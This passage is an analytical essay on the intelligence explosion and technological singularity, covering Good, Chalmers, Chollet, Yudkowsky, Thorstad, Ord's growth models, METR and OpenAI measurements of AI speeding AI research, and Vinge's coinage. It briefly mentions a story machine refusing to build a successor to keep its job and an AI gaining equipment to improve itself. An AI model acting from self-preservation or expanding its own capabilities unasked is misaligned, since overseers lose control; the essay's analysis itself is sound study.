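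For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods can produce intelligence but can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain may be another, because a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, so an AI built in one of these ways would probably soon have a better successor.

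The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion, and Chalmers supplied a step that Good had skipped. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can then do the same.

Machine intelligence could keep improving forever without going far. Suppose that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before. The 49th generation is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If instead the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% above the start. To rule this out, Chalmers needed a "proportionality thesis", which says that whenever designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent systems rises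 at least in proportion. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose it takes designers two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and the speed would become infinite after four years. The designers become faster but not more intelligent. Either explosion could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he saw no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits.

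### More than one kind of intelligence

Chalmers's three levels rest on the assumption that intelligence comes in degrees. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, rejected this assumption in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist because every intelligence is specialized for some problem, such as living as an octopus or as a human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

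Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns, in which a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance predicts well for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, soon predicts well for any biased coin. A person can also notice when a coin alternates between heads and tails, which the rule cannot do. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think humans are as general as a system can be.

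Chalmers instead answered by stating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs an ability G that helps a system create successors with more of G, and another ability H that increases with G. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. This preserves the argument but weakens its conclusion. If G is programming, people can expect an explosion in science, politics or wisdom only to the extent that those abilities increase with programming ability. Chalmers thought that scientific ability was a better candidate for H than happiness, though a brilliant designer might learn to build happy systems without being happy.

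A problem of measurement remains even for a single ability. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. The claim that design ability rises "in proportion" to intelligence therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Chalmers required a scale that agrees with people's intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing people with one another, and perhaps with animals, so they are a poor guide to what "twice as intelligent as Einstein" would mean.

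### One person or a whole research community

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of people work together to design a modern computer, using tools and knowledge inherited from many more. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be less capable than the community that built it. Good's inference that the machine could design something better than itself would then fail.

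Chollet made this objection in 2017, writing that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than any one person to create a greater one by itself. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries quotes Chiang's essay making the same point, that recursive self-improvement takes place at the level of human civilization, not of individuals. Both accepted that improvements lead to further improvements, but denied that one machine could carry out the whole process alone.

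In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky's main counterexamples are games. People had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, with the help of books and teachers. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after playing against itself for three days. In chess, the champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky took Kasparov's win as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow link between them.

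These examples differ from research in ways that make them weaker evidence. A chess team has to settle on one move at a time, whereas a research community can divide its problems among its members. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games cheaply because the rules of Go are simple and exact. An AI researcher, human or machine, has to run experiments that take time and use expensive computers.

A better answer is that a machine need not work alone. Once a company has trained one AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and by the estimate mentioned earlier, these copies could soon do the work of millions of top researchers. Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether such a system is called one agent or a hundred. Unlike the members of a human community, the copies may all share the same blind spots. Still, the objection shows only that Good set his standard too low.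 It doesn't show that machines can't meet a higher one.

### When each improvement is harder than the last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He argued against the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are wary and in deep water.

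Thorstad cited figures showing that research productivity had fallen in several industries. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the computer industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad also expected bottlenecks and physical limits, since even a superb designer has to wait for mines, factories and power stations.

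Thorstad particularly criticized Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argued that Chalmers confused intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and his success could equally be evidence that his design ability was enormous. Both criticisms seem right, and Chalmers had little other evidence for the thesis.

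The figures on research are less damaging. They measure how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, as Thorstad makes clear in a note. Chips kept improving while that measure fell eighteen-fold because companies spent far more on research. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra research themselves. A better AI system can help build its successor, whereas a new drug does not usually help chemists find the next one. Whether the problems get harder therefore matters less than whether they get harder faster than the designers get better, and evidence from drug research cannot settle that question.

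Even so, as Thorstad says, a small loss in each generation adds up. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 95% as large as the one before, the machines never become more than about seven times as intelligent as they were at the start. Most people would say the gap between a person and a mouse is far larger, but a sevenfold increase would still be a very large change. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He added that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

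Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cited research by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The chess result, however, depends on the scale used. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points every year is improving exponentially by that measure. Thorstad's evidence, like Chalmers's thesis, is weakened by the lack of a natural unit for intelligence.

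### Brains, bodies and libraries

Chollet had a more basic reason for doubting that anyone could make a mind more and more intelligent by improving its design. He thought intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as much as on a brain. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of a few thousand words and never seen writing. Today, the people with the highest IQs do not gain power in proportion to their IQs. Chollet concluded that our surroundings, not our brains, limit what we can do, and that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

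Yudkowsky replied that children may need company only because evolution could rely on their having it, so their need is weak evidence of what an engineer could build. He also argued that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains have nearly the same size and design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, nor did it run ten thousand times faster. And if surroundings set the limit, it is hard to explain why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees on the same planet. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold instead of a thousandfold. The number is invented, but it is hard to believe there would be no speed-up, since that would mean brains did not limit research at all.

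The cultural part of Chollet's argument has lost force since 2017. Developers now train AI systems on much of what people have written, so a new system begins with much of the culture that Chollet thought a solitary brain would lack. His examples show that a mind needs this inheritance, but they don't rule out that a mind with it could surpass the people who created it.

Chiang raised a different doubt about general ability, asking how far anyone can optimize one system for every possible situation at once, including those nobody has yet met. He allowed that some improvement is presumably possible, but said that an explosion implies almost no limit. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects unlimited growth, but Good's conclusion that machines would leave people far behind requires only that the limit is far above the human level. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker,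 Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang as saying that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" what it assumes. The assumption about culture, however, has become more plausible in the years since his essay.

### Machines that could but don't

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better machines and that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the machine or its owners may decide not to build them. Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment.

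Chalmers allowed for such cases by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought the most likely reason an explosion would not happen was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the next step. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Good had feared the same competition in 1998. Neither opinion is much evidence of what governments will do, but Chalmers's argument leaves open that a technically possible explosion could still depend on a political choice.

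### Good's definition and the AI of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that no person had achieved. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It failed, but it improved on a long-standing result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey the hypothesis. In September, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the second ever solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

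These results are superhuman by any reasonable standard, but Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to produce fine poetry at high speed. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because people and computers can check a finished proof step by step, so a system can make a vast number of attempts and discard the failures. No such check exists for a political judgment, a novel or the choice of a research program.

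No system of late 2026 meets Good's definition. His argument depends on machines' ability to design better machines, and AI companies' need for human researchers is a rough test of that ability. If the companies had a system that far surpassed every person at designing AI, they would have little use for the thousands of researchers they employ, except to supervise it. They still rely on people for much more than supervision.

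Chalmers's thresholds are lower. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, AI systems outperform an average person at so much of the intellectual work done on a computer that they have arguably reached that level, the first of his thresholds. The case for AI+ is harder to make, since the same systems can surpass the best mathematicians and still be less dependable than an ordinary office worker at some everyday task.

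An intelligence explosion could start before any machine meets Good's definition. Chalmers gave a version of the argument that does not require general intelligence. In it, an explosion can start from any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, in principle even from below the human level. A system that was excellent at AI research would be enough, even if it was mediocre at poetry. The proofs of 2026 are only indirect evidence here because, as Thorstad argued about Turing, talent of one kind is not the same as the ability to design intelligent machines. The systems' own contribution to AI research would be more direct evidence.

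Good expected that, before the ultraintelligent machine was built, people and computers working in very close partnership would achieve the best intellectual feats, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. The mathematicians who directed OpenAI's 10,000 agents fit his description of a partnership well, but his division of labor is more doubtful in their case because the agents found the singularity themselves.

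## Whether self-improvement could produce a singularity in the mathematical sense

Good did not say how quickly each generation of machines would follow the last. Improvement can go on forever without anything becoming infinite, so whether machines designing better machines could produce a mathematical singularity depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes. Since 1985, several researchers have modeled this with equations. Some of the equations reach infinity at a finite date and others don't, often depending on a quantity that nobody can measure precisely.

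### Computers that speed up their own designers

The simplest version is Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion of 1985, in which AIs doing research take 2 years to double the speed of the computers they run on, then 1 year to double it again, then half a year, and so on. After t years the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its initial value, a hyperbola that grows without bound as t approaches 4.

This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that the researchers need only time to think. In chip research, each doubling has taken more work than the last, as Thorstad's figures show, and chipmakers also have to build factories.

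The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that still gives a singularity. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Moravec found that speeds don't have to double with each generation. Suppose the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, and each generation takes the same amount of work to design. If the first takes 2 years, the later ones take 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. But if generation n is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The machines would get through a million generations in less than 29 years but never complete infinitely many, and their speed would grow exponentially. Moravec eventually found that the boundary is only slightly above this case. Speed has to grow faster than the product n × log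 n × log(log n) and so on.

### Adding researchers and using up ideas

Better software can also provide more researchers instead of faster ones. Economists who model this usually start from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the capability of AI and k and r are constants. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, and if r is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

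The exponent comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68% more progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

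If AI systems do all the research, L is no longer a separate quantity. It equals CA, where C is the available computing power and A is now the efficiency with which AI systems use it. Substituting this into Jones's equation, with C held constant, gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. Every improvement in efficiency adds researchers and also uses up some of the easier ideas. Only if λ is greater than β do the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and only then does A reach infinity.

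A small difference in β can therefore determine whether A becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose λ is 0.75 and A initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. If β is 0.6, A becomes infinite after about 9.6 years. If β is 0.9, A is about 116 times its starting value after 10 years, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every year.

The ratio λ/β is the number of times that efficiency doubles in the long run when research input doubles, and a singularity requires it to be above 1. The figures quoted earlier for technology as a whole, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give a ratio of about 0.3. AI software seems easier to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is above 1, but the range is far too wide to rule out a value below 1.

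Ord points out that A in this model is efficiency, so the result is an explosion of labor. AI systems could also do research to make themselves more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, though nobody has an equally good equation for intelligence.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord's own argument begins with the formula dA/dt = kA^r, in which any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. This follows from assuming that progress depends on a power of A. Some other formulas allow growth faster than exponential without a singularity.

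Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. The time that A needs to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If A grows at the rate f(A), the total time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, so A reaches infinity at time 1. If f(A) is A log A, the total is infinite, even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Log A then grows exponentially, so A squares itself at regular intervals. If it does so once a year and starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten years it has 1,025 digits, but it is finite at every date.

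Ord thinks A log A could describe a community of A AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Kurzweil had suggested the same formula because it avoids an infinity. But the range of formulas that give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is narrow. Both A^1.001 and A(log A)² would produce a singularity, and a little duplicated effort could bring growth back down to exponential or below. Ord says this would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvements happened continuously.

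### Improvements that arrive in steps

AI systems don't improve continuously, because a company has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and it can last months or years. The squeal of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker also builds up in steps, as the sound travels round the circuit, but those steps are short enough to treat as continuous.

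Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A², so that it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Each round adds a finite amount, and if all rounds take the same time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so A stays finite. In the continuous version of this rule, A becomes infinite by the end of the first round, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The infinity comes from assuming that every improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord shows that A also stays finite without discrete rounds if progress depends on the value A had a fixed time earlier.

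A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so that the gains do not approach a ceiling.

Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n of the time of the first, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This produces no singularity because the total time is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first and adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity in finite time.

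The theorem is correct, but the timing of these examples shows that the distinction may matter little in practice. Suppose the first round takes a year and A starts at 1. In the example without a singularity, A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. The example with a singularity takes about 100 years to reach infinity, and a year before that date the total gain is still only about 461. Someone living through both processes would certainly not consider the second more explosive. In a related point about risk, Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

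A falling doubling time is a sign of super-exponential growth, but a singularity also requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. In the example where each round adds A², the doubling time falls towards zero, but every round takes as long as the last, so there is no singularity.

### How short a round could become

No theorem rules out generation times shrinking to zero, so the case against a singularity depends on how people make AI systems. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves and how long the improvement takes to feed back. They use "effective compute" to measure the possible gains. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to multiply the older model's computing power to match the newer one without better algorithms.

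| What AI improves | Main delay | Type of explosion | Chance that progress would accelerate | Further growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | Software | About 50% | About 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology: the quality of chips | Many months to put new designs into production | AI-technology (software and chip technology) | About 75% | About 10⁶-fold more |
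| Chip production: the number of chips, made by robots | Years to build factories | Full-stack (all three) | About 90% | About 10⁵-fold more, and another 10⁹-fold with all the sun's energy |

The percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. "Accelerate" means that each jump in capability takes less time than the one before. The software loop is the quickest but the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. Adding chip production makes acceleration much more likely, because robots that can build robots multiply as long as they have materials, but each cycle of that loop now takes years. A mathematical singularity would need a loop that keeps going while its cycles become arbitrarily short.

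Some loops are much shorter than three months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that organizes its work, in seconds. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. He thinks AI could cut the delays in any of the loops by a large factor, but that each delay has some minimum. He has not proved this engineering judgment, though it is hard to imagine how anyone could design, train and test a model in no time.

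An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a minimum round length. Suppose the first round takes 13 weeks, every later round is 10% shorter, and each raises A by 10%. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into 130 weeks, so A becomes infinite after two and a half years. If no round can take less than a week, the rounds stop shrinking after about 121 weeks, when A is only about 11 times its starting value. A then grows by 10% a week, or about 142-fold a year, compared with 46% a year at the start. The curve would look almost the same as the one headed for infinity until shortly before week 130.

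Ord expects an explosion to go through phases like these. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens. The laws of physics might set that ceiling, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might impose one much earlier. This sequence depends on each round raising A by a constant factor. If the gains shrink instead, there may be no fast exponential phase.

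Davidson and colleagues also expect limits. They estimate that all three loops together could increase effective compute by a factor of about 10²⁴ using only the earth's resources. They equate this with roughly eight jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models.

### A score that reaches infinity

Ord argues that some measures of AI could have a coordinate singularity, meaning that they could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has one at the event horizon. The infinity there comes from the description's coordinates, and physicists took decades to establish that better coordinates remove it.

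An AI system that makes a mistake in 1% of its tasks averages one mistake per 100 tasks. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it averages one per 1,000, and if it stops making mistakes, the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. But over the same improvement, its reliability rises only from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

The best-known measure of progress in AI, the "time horizon" of the evaluation nonprofit METR, could become infinite even if a model's abilities were still limited. METR describes the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers record how long tasks take people and how often a model succeeds at them, then fit a curve to find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that could do every task of this kind, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. It might still be unable to learn from experience or have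 original ideas, and another model might solve harder problems with less computing power.

METR's results give some reason to think that time horizons on checkable tasks could keep growing for a long time while the judgment needed to direct research lags behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months, and that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

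Other disagreements about scale matter less for a singularity. The choice of scale can change how fast growth appears, as it does with chess ratings, but when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Only switching from an open-ended scale to one with a maximum, such as a percentage, can remove the infinity.

### How fast AI is improving AI

Until 2026, people could only argue about how strong the software loop was. That year, METR and OpenAI began to measure it inside AI companies.

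For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and saw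 no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration is well supported, but the 80% figure is much less certain, and METR presents it that way.

Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through better software and more computing power. If only the software part speeds up, it has to grow 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labor, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles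 on a speed-up of about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, but people are not good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

The last of these steps also matters for the shape of the curve. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If the help grows faster than the difficulty, progress accelerates further, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it does grow faster again depends on how λ compares with β, and one year of fast progress can't settle that.

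OpenAI instead measures the research work its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, put this work at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

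These figures show that the loop exists and has become much stronger, but they give very little indication of where it leads. A success rate of 46% can double only once more before it nears 100%, and two measurements fit a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola equally well. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggest, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks.

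METR's doubling also fits several curves. AI tools may have raised the pace once, and it will now stay at the new level, or the pace may still be climbing. Epoch AI's index, on which the Anthropic measure is based, shows an earlier one-off change of this kind. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by the old pace. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Those models do make continuing acceleration more likely, but they are few and recent.

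Even clear evidence of continuing acceleration would not establish a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, growth would be super-exponential, and the measure would be about 310 times as large after a year. But treated as continuous growth, with t in months, the curve is e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. The same three months could also be the start of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date or one that flattens, because the outcome depends on growth that has not happened yet.

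Ord therefore wants to know how long each cycle of self-improvement takes, as well as how much it adds, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. If the time needed to train a new model fell from three months to three weeks and then to three days, that would be better evidence for a long super-exponential phase than another doubling of a benchmark score. If training time stayed near three months, that loop could not produce a mathematical singularity, however much each new model improved on the last.

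## Vernor Vinge's singularity: the limit of what people can predict

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the technological singularity its name. He used "singularity" for a limit on what people can predict. He thought that once minds greater than human ones drive events, people cannot know what will happen next. He did not expect anything to become infinite, and in 1998 he called that implication probably the greatest weakness of the word. Whether this limit on prediction exists depends on how different those minds would be from ours, which equations for growth don't describe.

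### From a conference panel to a novel

Vinge first used the term in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference with the researcher Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. In a Wired interview reprinted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he recalled saying that human-level AI would shake the world, and that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He probably thought of the comparison with a black hole, from which people can get only a few types of information, while he was speaking. He thought the name was the only thing he had said that made a difference.

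Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion column for the magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the column as its earliest example of this use. Vinge wrote that history would reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed this already troubled a number of science fiction writers. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

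A novelist can describe a starship without knowing how to build it, but has to think of a character's ideas before putting them on the page. An author can spend a week working out what a character sees in a second, or look up what the character is supposed to know. This makes the character quicker or better informed than the author, but the character's thoughts are still ones the author could have. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to plausible science, had once been able to place minds beyond their own millions of years in the future. They then found that their most careful extrapolations led to such minds much sooner, and Vinge later described them as facing "an opaque wall across the future".

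Most writers have worked around this limit, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes several of their methods. Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) connects a computer to a chimpanzee instead of a person. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), where altered cells transform humanity, people who are immune to the change watch it happen. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) shows the remaking of the solar system through characters who stay recognizably human. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the critical years in stasis fields, which suspend time inside them, and emerge after the rest of humanity has gone. Vinge implies that a singularity happened but never shows it.

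Vinge told the science fiction website io9 that his later Zones of Thought novels make the singularity depend on place instead of time. Technology can advance much further in some regions of the galaxy than in others, so he could set his adventures where readers can still understand the minds involved.

The writers' trouble is real, but it is weak evidence about how well people can forecast. A novelist has to describe particular thoughts and events, but a forecast can be useful without them.

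### Four routes and a comparison with the rise of humankind

Vinge made his full case in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. As Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put it, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era would end shortly afterward. He saw four ways in which this could happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
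- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was also confident because there were several routes, so if one failed, the others would remain open. They are less independent than they look, because the first three rely heavily on better hardware. He based his timing mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to the same dates in notes for a talk at an AI conference.

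Vinge also thought that intelligence amplification, his term for improving people through computers and networks, was very likely an easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. This looks wrong so far, since by 2026 AI systems had advanced much faster than brain interfaces or biological enhancement.

Vinge explained why the change would be so great by comparing it with the rise of humans. Natural selection tests a new design in the real world, by letting animals live or die. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such experiments faster still. Vinge expected developments once thought to be a million years away to arrive within a century, and he thought the old rules might stop applying "in the blink of an eye".

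Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann but distinguishes von Neumann's idea from Vinge's own. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. By this definition, cheap fusion power, a cure for aging and a city on Mars would not amount to a singularity, however quickly they arrived, because a singularity requires superhuman minds to drive progress.

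Robin Hanson, the economist who described growth as a series of exponential modes, thought the comparison with human evolution could not support Vinge's timing. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open email debate followed. During that debate, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman minds and an unimaginable world at some point in the next billion years. Vinge expected the superhuman minds within decades and the unimaginable world a few years later. Hanson understood Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and he gave two facts against this. Progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster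 over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Both facts count against a simple link between the speed of thought and the speed of progress. The second is weaker evidence now than it was in 1998, when computers did calculations for researchers but could not do research. AI systems can now do research, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress has therefore accelerated, but only in one field, and this is a far smaller change than the rise of humankind.

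### Fast minds and better minds

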